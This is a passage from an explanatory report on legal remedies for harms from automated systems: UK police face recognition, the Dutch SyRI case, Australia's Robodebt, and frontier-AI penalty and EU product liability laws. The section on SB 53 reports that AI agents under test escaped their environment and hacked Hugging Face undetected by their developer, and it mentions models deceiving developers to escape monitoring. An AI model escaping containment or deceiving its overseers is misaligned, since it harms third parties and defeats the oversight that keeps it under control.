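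Full use resumed after April 2023, when the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, reported that the police could operate the software without a risk of bias. ITV's *South Wales Police to bring back facial recognition cameras* (2023) also quotes the campaign group Big Brother Watch, which replied that the same report confirmed significant race and sex bias at other settings. Both can be right because the software scores how closely two faces match, and the police choose how high a score triggers an alert.

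The bias test was a real improvement that the force had not made before the ruling, but many of the other changes were to documents. By August 2025 Britain's data protection regulator had "a high level of assurance" in the force's live face recognition, and the main improvements it still wanted were to retention records and policy reviews (ICO's *South Wales Police and Gwent Police Data protection audit report* (2025)). Biometric Update's *Facial recognition cost, false alerts for Wales police falling over time* counted 16 deployments in part of 2025, compared with one in 2020 and 2021 together.

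The Court of Appeal's decision is a precedent for every force in England and Wales, but London's Metropolitan Police did not replace its policy until September 2024. In February 2024, its system had matched Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, with his brother, who was on a watchlist. Officers stopped Thompson near London Bridge and threatened to arrest him when he declined to give his fingerprints. Three weeks later the force decided to review its policy. Thompson sued in May, together with Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch. The police agreed to pay him an undisclosed sum for the mistaken stop, while Bridges, whom no officer had stopped, received no money.

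The new policy allows live face recognition at hotspots for crime or missing persons, to protect major events and infrastructure, and where intelligence suggests a wanted person will be present. A crime hotspot is an area 300 to 500 metres across that ranks in the top quarter of its police district for crime or for how fast crime is rising. About a quarter of even the safest district therefore qualifies, although senior officers must still find each deployment proportionate.

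Thompson and Carlo argued that the police policy on live facial recognition left officers too much discretion. The High Court dismissed their claim on April 21, 2026, because the policy had filled the gaps identified in *Bridges*. *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* (Page, 2026) notes that the narrow challenge left significant questions unanswered. The claimants had not argued that the policy was disproportionate or that it breached the equality duty, and the judges declined to consider the effects of permanent cameras.

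Meanwhile, face recognition has spread in London. During a six-month pilot in Croydon, police mounted cameras on lampposts and other street furniture. More than 470,000 people passed them, and police made 173 arrests, about one for every 2,700 people. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reported plans to put such cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of the year. In November 2026, 100 officers began testing handheld face scanners, according to Big Brother Watch (2026).

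### SyRI and the law behind it

SyRI, short for *Systeem Risico Indicatie*, was a Dutch system for detecting fraud in benefits, allowances and taxes. Government bodies pooled their records about residents, and software flagged people as worth investigating. Human rights organisations and other parties challenged the legislation behind it.

The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (February 5, 2020) found that the legislation violated the right to private life. The court accepted the state's pressing need to detect fraud but held that the legislation did not fairly balance that aim against people's privacy. The system's secrecy counted heavily against the legislation, as OpenGlobalRights' *Landmark judgment from Netherlands on digital welfare states* explains. The government had not disclosed the risk model, so outsiders could not check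 why it had flagged someone.

ESCR-Net's *Nederlands Juristen Comite voor Mensenrechten et al v Netherlands* (2020) describes the result as an order to stop using SyRI. Dommering's Dutch case note (2020) more precisely calls it a declaration that the legislation was not binding. The difference hardly mattered because SyRI had no other legal basis. The government did not appeal, and the system ended.

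The people SyRI had flagged do not appear to have received any money or a review of the investigations that followed. Officials did not have to notify them individually, so many probably never knew about their scores and, like rejected job applicants, could hardly sue over them. They did gain an end to the scoring, though perhaps not a permanent one. In 2024 the Dutch parliament passed a broader law on sharing data between public bodies, which critics had nicknamed "Super SyRI".

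### Robodebt and the arithmetic of averaging

Australia's Robodebt scheme relied on a single division and used no machine learning. From 2015 to 2019, the government averaged a person's annual income from tax records over the year's fortnights, then compared the result with the income the person had reported each fortnight while claiming benefits.

Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 from July to December, then loses her job and claims benefits from January to June. She truthfully reports no income in those months. Averaging her income over the year's 26 fortnights gives A$1,000 per fortnight, so she seems to have hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight she claimed. The scheme required her to explain the discrepancy, and if she did not, the government treated the difference as a debt.

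The scheme claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people in this way and collected about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. A tribunal that hears benefit appeals had rejected averaging many times, but each decision settled only one person's debt.

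Deanna Amato, a local government employee, learned of her alleged debt in January 2019, when the government took her entire tax refund of A$1,709.87. It said she owed A$2,754 in student support from 2012, and it had sent its letters to an old address (Carney, 2019). Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service, took her case to the Federal Court. *Government loses robodebt case in Federal Court*, in The Canberra Times, reports that the government conceded days before the hearing. On November 27 the court declared, with both sides' consent, that the debt had no lawful basis. The orders called the decision that she owed money "irrational" in the legal sense.

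The declaration did not by itself end the practice. The government had already told staff in an internal email of November 19 to stop basing debts on averaging alone, and lawyers filed a class action the same day. It probably made the change because it faced losing in public. Once it had conceded Amato's case, it had no good defense in hundreds of thousands of similar ones, and in 2020 it promised to refund the money and cancel the remaining debts.

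### Two settlements

The class action had about 648,000 members, including many whose debts were not based on averaging. In June 2021 the court approved a settlement of A$112 million, which included legal costs. The Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* describes the payment as interest on the money that the government had wrongly held. The payment did not compensate people for distress.

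Because of the government's concessions, its officials had also not had to explain in court what they knew. In 2022 and 2023, a Royal Commission, a public inquiry with power to demand documents, investigated this. Documents from the inquiry supported a new claim of misfeasance in public office, which requires proof that officials knew they were acting unlawfully or were recklessly indifferent to whether they were. Two class members tried to reopen the settlement, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay up to A$548.5 million more.

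| Part of the new settlement | Maximum |
|---|---|
| Compensation | A$475 million |
| Running the payment scheme | A$60 million |
| Legal costs | A$13.5 million |

Justice Jonathan Beach approved the deal on June 23, 2026. About 125,000 people had registered, according to SBS, or 29 percent of those the scheme had wrongly billed. The compensation also covers a A$35 million commission for the company that helped fund the litigation, so the average payment can be at most about A$3,500. The funder has appealed, as Caulfield (2026) reports in *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*, and a larger commission would leave less for the victims.

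People who repaid an unlawful debt can take A$1,750 without providing evidence. Those who never paid can get A$1,000 if they show that the demand harmed them. Anyone with a larger loss can ask for an individual assessment, which allows up to A$50,000 for a psychiatric illness. If the debts contributed to someone's death, relatives can claim for their own psychiatric illness. Services Australia expects the fixed payments to arrive between October 2026 and March 2027, and the individually assessed ones from mid-2028, more than eight years after Amato's declaration (*New robodebt class action settlement*).

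### Why the outcomes differed

| | Bridges | SyRI | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was unlawful | Police rules and checks | The legislation itself | Debts that the legislation did not allow |
| Who could repair it | The police | Parliament | Parliament |
| Money taken | None | None by the system itself | A$751 million |
| Group claim for damages | No practical route | Not available | Class action |
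| Result | Better rules, wider use | System ended | Refunds and two settlements |

Whether a system survives seems to depend partly on whether the court rejects only its safeguards or its whole legal basis, and partly on whether officials can fix the defect themselves. South Wales Police could write a new watchlist policy on its own. SyRI ended even though the court accepted its purpose and objected largely to missing safeguards. Those safeguards were missing from the legislation, so officials could not add them on their own. Australia's government could in theory have asked parliament to authorise averaging, but it would have had to defend charging people for money they did not owe.

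Compensation depended on whether the state had taken something a court could quantify. The Australian government had a record of every dollar it had collected, so refunds were easy to calculate. A court would have valued Bridges's loss at a small sum at most, and the harm to people on SyRI's lists depended on what investigators did next.

Procedural rules also affected whether people could claim damages as a group. Australian law allows class actions for damages. England has no general equivalent, and in 2021 the UK Supreme Court rejected such a claim against Google over iPhone users' data. Dutch organisations could not claim damages for a group in suits begun before 2020, which included the SyRI case. Even if they could have, it would have been hard to find the members of a class action over SyRI.

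### Declarations against a private developer

A declaration is much weaker against a company than against a public authority. The right to private life that Bridges and the SyRI claimants relied on binds public authorities, so someone suing a developer normally needs another law, such as data protection or consumer law. A company needs no special legal authority to sell software, so it may carry on with everything the declaration does not cover. Clearview AI has left most of its European fines unpaid, so a declaration alone would have little effect on it.

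A declaration can still help when money depends on the legal question it answers. If a court declared that a hiring software company is liable for discrimination as an employer's agent, the applicant who sued could rely on the ruling in a later claim for damages, and other applicants could cite it as precedent. Developers can also seek a declaration, for instance to find out whether a new law covers their product before they risk a fine.

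Rulings against governments can also affect the companies that supply them. The Japanese company NEC, which makes the Welsh police's face recognition software, was not a defendant in Bridges, and the force still uses its product. But British police now have to satisfy themselves that face recognition software is not biased before they use it, so a developer that refuses to let anyone test its software may lose the contract.

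## Penalties for frontier AI developers and the EU's new product liability rules

A company needs no special legal authority to build a powerful AI model, so lawmakers who want to control the company have to write new duties and set the consequences for breaking them. California, New York and the EU now threaten fines against developers of the most capable systems, known as frontier models. The EU has also rewritten its product liability law, which compensates people injured by defective products, to cover software.

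### What the American laws punish

California's Senate Bill 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. The law (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Anyone who releases such a model must publish a short report on it. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property.

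A large developer can owe up to $1 million per violation if it does not publish or send a required document, misleads the public about catastrophic risk, does not report a critical safety incident, or fails to follow its own framework. The state does not have to show that anyone was hurt. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. Injured people get no money under the law and cannot sue under it, though they can sue under California's companion chatbot law, SB 243.

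The law does more for employees than for victims. An employee who handles safety risks can sue if the company punishes her for reporting a catastrophic danger or a violation. Once she shows that her report contributed to the punishment, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. If she wins an injunction, it stays in force while the company appeals.

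New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027 and imposes similar duties. The legislature originally set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. An amendment cut these maximums to $1 million and $3 million, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

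The amended text, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, is stricter than California's law in some ways. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. They must also file a disclosure statement with a new state office and pay a share of the office's costs. If the statement is missing, they must pay $1,000 a day. The act includes an express provision that it creates no private right of action. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

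### The hack that SB 53 did not cover

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days, and that OpenAI found out only when Hugging Face told it.

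*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the hacks fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, although they were the kind of event people had in mind when they worried about losing control of AI. Most of the law's definition of a critical safety incident requires a death, an injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. An incident in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring can also qualify, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

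On November 16, 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI. The cover of his complaint lists the state's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which apply to every kind of business. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that he wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from the allegedly risky conduct. OpenAI responds that he has singled it out over a problem every major AI lab has found, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards and published technical reports. No court has ruled on the allegations.

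The older unfair competition law may also carry larger penalties than SB 53. It allows up to $2,500 per violation, with no overall cap. If a judge counted each misled Californian as one violation, a million of them would bring the maximum to $2.5 billion, which would take 2,500 separate violations to reach under SB 53. Judges have wide discretion over the count and usually impose far less than the maximum.

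Four advocacy groups filed their own suit that month against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) seeks an injunction but no damages. Private plaintiffs can sue under this law only if they have lost money or property. California's supreme court ruled in 2023 that staff time an organisation diverts to fight an unlawful practice can count as such a loss, and the groups will probably need to rely on that ruling.

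Nobody appears to have paid a penalty under SB 53 so far. OpenAI's public statements about monitoring and secure testing have still been useful, because much of Bonta's case compares them with what he says happened.

### Three percent of turnover

The EU's AI Act regulates "general-purpose" models, which can do many different tasks. Their developers must document how they built a model, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. Developers of the most powerful models must also test for and reduce serious risks, secure their systems and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine developers for breaking them since August 2, 2026.

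The Commission can fine a developer that breaks these rules intentionally or negligently, withholds information, refuses access to a model for testing, or ignores an order to fix a problem. As in California, the Commission does not have to show harm, and victims get none of the money. The maximum fine is 3 percent of the developer's worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher.

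| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fines possible from | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2026 |
| Maximum | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| Enforced by | Attorney general | Attorney general | European Commission |
| Maximum for one violation by Meta | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | About $6 billion |

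Meta reported revenue of about $201 billion for 2025, so it takes in $1 million in less than three minutes. If each authority has a 1 percent chance of imposing its maximum penalty, the expected cost to Meta is $10,000 in California and $60 million in the EU. OpenAI's 2025 revenue was about $13 billion, according to press reports, but its maximum EU fine would still be about $390 million.

The Commission is unlikely to impose a fine close to the maximum of 3 percent of a developer's worldwide turnover. It must consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, which allows fines of up to 6 percent of turnover. It does not appear to have fined any developer of a general-purpose model yet. Developers also have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

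Developers may worry more about the Commission's power to require a company to restrict a model, withdraw it from the European market or recall it. This would work much like California's power over Waymo's permits, except that the company can start selling the model before the regulator acts.

### When a $1 million fine can matter

A $1 million fine is a weak deterrent under the formula for when harm is profitable. If a developer could earn an extra $40 million by skipping a test that its framework promises and releasing a model two weeks early, it would come out $39 million ahead even if the fine were certain.

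But the violation may also raise what the company can expect to pay in later lawsuits. Suppose the model contributes to a disaster, and victims sue for $1.5 billion, the size of Anthropic's book settlement. If a public finding that the company broke its own safety rules raises their chance of winning from 5 to 8 percent, the company's expected cost rises by $45 million. Together with the fine, that increase makes skipping the test a bad decision.

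This effect is plausible because plaintiffs often struggle to show what a careful company would have done. Mark Walters lost against OpenAI partly for that reason. A published framework shows a jury what the company itself thought a careful company should do. SB 53 leaves all other legal claims intact, so a family could use the framework in an ordinary negligence suit. A company that sells to banks and governments may fear the publicity as much as the lawsuit.

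There are good reasons to doubt that this will work reliably. Developers write their own frameworks, so the law gives them a reason to promise less. They can redact trade secrets from what they publish. Incident reports go to the state confidentially, and the public gets only an annual summary without company names. A violation that nobody outside the government learns about cannot help a plaintiff or damage the developer's reputation. The effect also depends on the attorney general bringing cases, and a $1 million penalty may not cover the cost of bringing one.

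Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that SB 53 lost safety and liability provisions after the industry lobbied against them. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have capped the penalty for a first violation that caused serious harm at 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model. For a model that took $1 billion of computing to train, the maximum would have been $100 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024.

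Fines that don't require harm have a big advantage over compensation because the state can impose them before an incident, while the company can still pay. The advocacy groups note in their complaint that Anthropic warned investors in November 2026 that a catastrophic AI incident could do more damage than the whole insurance industry could cover. As with Clearview, damages beyond what the developer owns would neither reach the victims nor deter it further, so for harms of that size the state has to act beforehand.

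### Software as a product

Most injuries are far smaller, and the EU has chosen to address them through compensation. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, which did not make clear whether software was a product.

The new directive treats software as a product, including AI systems that people use over the internet. If it applied in California, it would settle OpenAI's dispute with bereaved families there, in which the company argues that ChatGPT is a service. Open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside commercial activity, but a company that builds it into a commercial product is liable for that product.

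Liability under the new EU rules is strict, but the injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. A product is defective if it is not as safe as people are entitled to expect. Courts must take into account that some systems keep learning after sale. A manufacturer can be liable for a bad update or for failing to supply a necessary one. Terms of service cannot exclude or limit this liability.

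The directive covers these kinds of damage:

- death and physical injury;
- psychological harm that doctors recognise as a medical condition;
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and things used only for work;
- destroyed or corrupted data, unless the person used the data for work.

The old directive excluded property damage below €500 and let countries cap a manufacturer's total liability for deaths and injuries caused by identical products. The new one drops both limits.

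### How one claim would work

Suppose Sofia, a translator in Porto, has diabetes. In 2027 she subscribes to an app that uses an AI model to suggest insulin doses from photographs of her meals. One evening it suggests 24 units when she needs 6. She faints on the stairs and breaks her hip. She loses €9,000 in earnings, spends €3,000 on care, and breaks a €400 phone and a €1,100 laptop that she uses only for work.

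Under the EU's new product liability rules, a person harmed by an AI app can sue its maker. She can also sue the company that supplied the AI model, if the model was the defective part, and either company would owe her the full amount. If the manufacturer has no base in the EU, she can sue its importer or its authorised representative there. She does not have to persuade an American court to hear her case.

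Sofia has a screenshot and her hospital records, but the app's maker has the test results. Once she has shown that her claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. This is a bigger change than it would be in the United States, because most European courts have no equivalent of American discovery. The company can also ask for relevant evidence from her.

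The court must then presume that the app was defective if the company refused to disclose the evidence, if the app broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. A fourfold overdose for an ordinary dinner looks like an obvious malfunction. Since fainting is a typical result of too much insulin, the court would also presume that the defect caused her fall.

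If the company discloses everything and the model is still too complex for anyone to explain, Sofia only has to show that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely. The court then presumes that defect or link. Developers object that they could lose cases because nobody understands their models. Supporters of the rule answer that the company chose to sell a system it could not explain, and that the injured person would otherwise bear the consequences of that choice.

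The company can rebut any of these presumptions, for instance by proving that Sofia had photographed someone else's dinner. If she ignored a clear warning, the court may reduce her award. The company can also avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. AI developers will probably use this defence often, although the directive lets member states restrict it.

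If she wins, Sofia gets €12,400, but nothing for the laptop. Any payment for pain depends on Portuguese law. The directive does not provide for punitive damages, so its effect on the company depends on how many people claim. If the app injures 1,000 people as badly as Sofia, a tenth of them sue, and 80 percent of those win, the company pays about €1 million for €12.4 million of harm. Consumer organisations can bring claims for a group under a separate EU law, which could considerably raise the share of the harm the company pays for.

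A harder case is a chatbot that gives dangerous advice. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on an Austrian newspaper that had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. The court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The new directive also does not count information as a product. A developer will say that a chatbot's answer is information, and the victim will say that the software producing it is defective. The victim seems to have the better argument, because a chatbot writes its advice for one person and the developer can change how it does so. No court has decided the question.

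The directive takes effect only through national laws, which the 27 member states have until December 9, 2026 to pass. Governments often miss such deadlines, and it is unclear how many will meet this one. If Portugal were late, Sofia could not rely on the directive directly against a private company. Portuguese judges would have to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible, and she might be able to claim her loss from the state.

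### The directive the EU withdrew

The Product Liability Directive would not help many of the people whose cases have reached American courts. It does not cover discrimination, invasions of privacy or purely financial losses, so a tenant wrongly rejected by software could not use it. Only individuals can claim under it, not companies, so Hugging Face and Wolf River Electric could not use it either.

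In September 2022, the Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have covered fault-based claims in some of these cases. A person who suspected that a high-risk AI system had harmed her could have asked a court to order disclosure of evidence about it. If she then proved that the company had broken a relevant duty, the court could have presumed that the breach caused the AI's harmful output. A rejected job applicant could have used these rules, which would have made existing claims for damages easier to prove without creating new ones.

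In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Several governments and much of the industry thought that the AI Act and the new product rules were enough, and the Commission was by then trying to make its digital laws less burdensome. Consumer groups and Axel Voss, the member of the European Parliament in charge of the proposal, objected that victims would face 27 different national systems. They have a point, since the people left out are those who find it hardest to learn what the software did. Europeans can still use national discrimination law and the GDPR, which allows compensation for misuse of personal data.

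### Fifty states or one standard

American developers also complain about differing rules. Curl and Rozenshtein count more than 1,200 state AI bills in 2025, of which almost 150 became law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports that President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard". Developers also argue that disclosure reveals trade secrets. xAI made that objection when it sued over a separate California law on training data, according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025).

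The argument that a patchwork of state laws burdens companies is strong for a small company that sells hiring software in 50 states, but much weaker for frontier developers. Only a few states regulate frontier developers, and New York rewrote its act to use California's definitions. A company can meet both states' reporting deadlines by reporting within 72 hours. Both states let their agencies accept equivalent federal incident reports, and California's SB 53 bars cities and counties from adding their own rules. The heaviest duties apply only to companies with over $500 million in revenue, and California's legislature found that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily.

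OpenAI had opposed SB 53. In August 2026, a month after the Hugging Face hack, it asked California to strengthen the law, according to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026). The request may have been sincere, though OpenAI also had an interest in looking cooperative while the attorney general was investigating.

An executive order cannot cancel a state law. Congress has to override it, which lawyers call pre-emption, or a court has to strike it down. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, and Congress does not appear to have passed such a moratorium since. The Justice Department joined xAI's challenge to Colorado's AI discrimination law in April 2026, but there is no sign of a federal suit against SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

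For injured people, whether a federal law overrides SB 53 matters less than what else it overrides, because SB 53 gives them no compensation. A law that displaced only state rules written for frontier models would leave negligence and product liability claims intact, and probably Bonta's suit as well. A broader law could also end the families' cases against OpenAI, and the United States has no federal law like the EU's directive under which they could sue instead.
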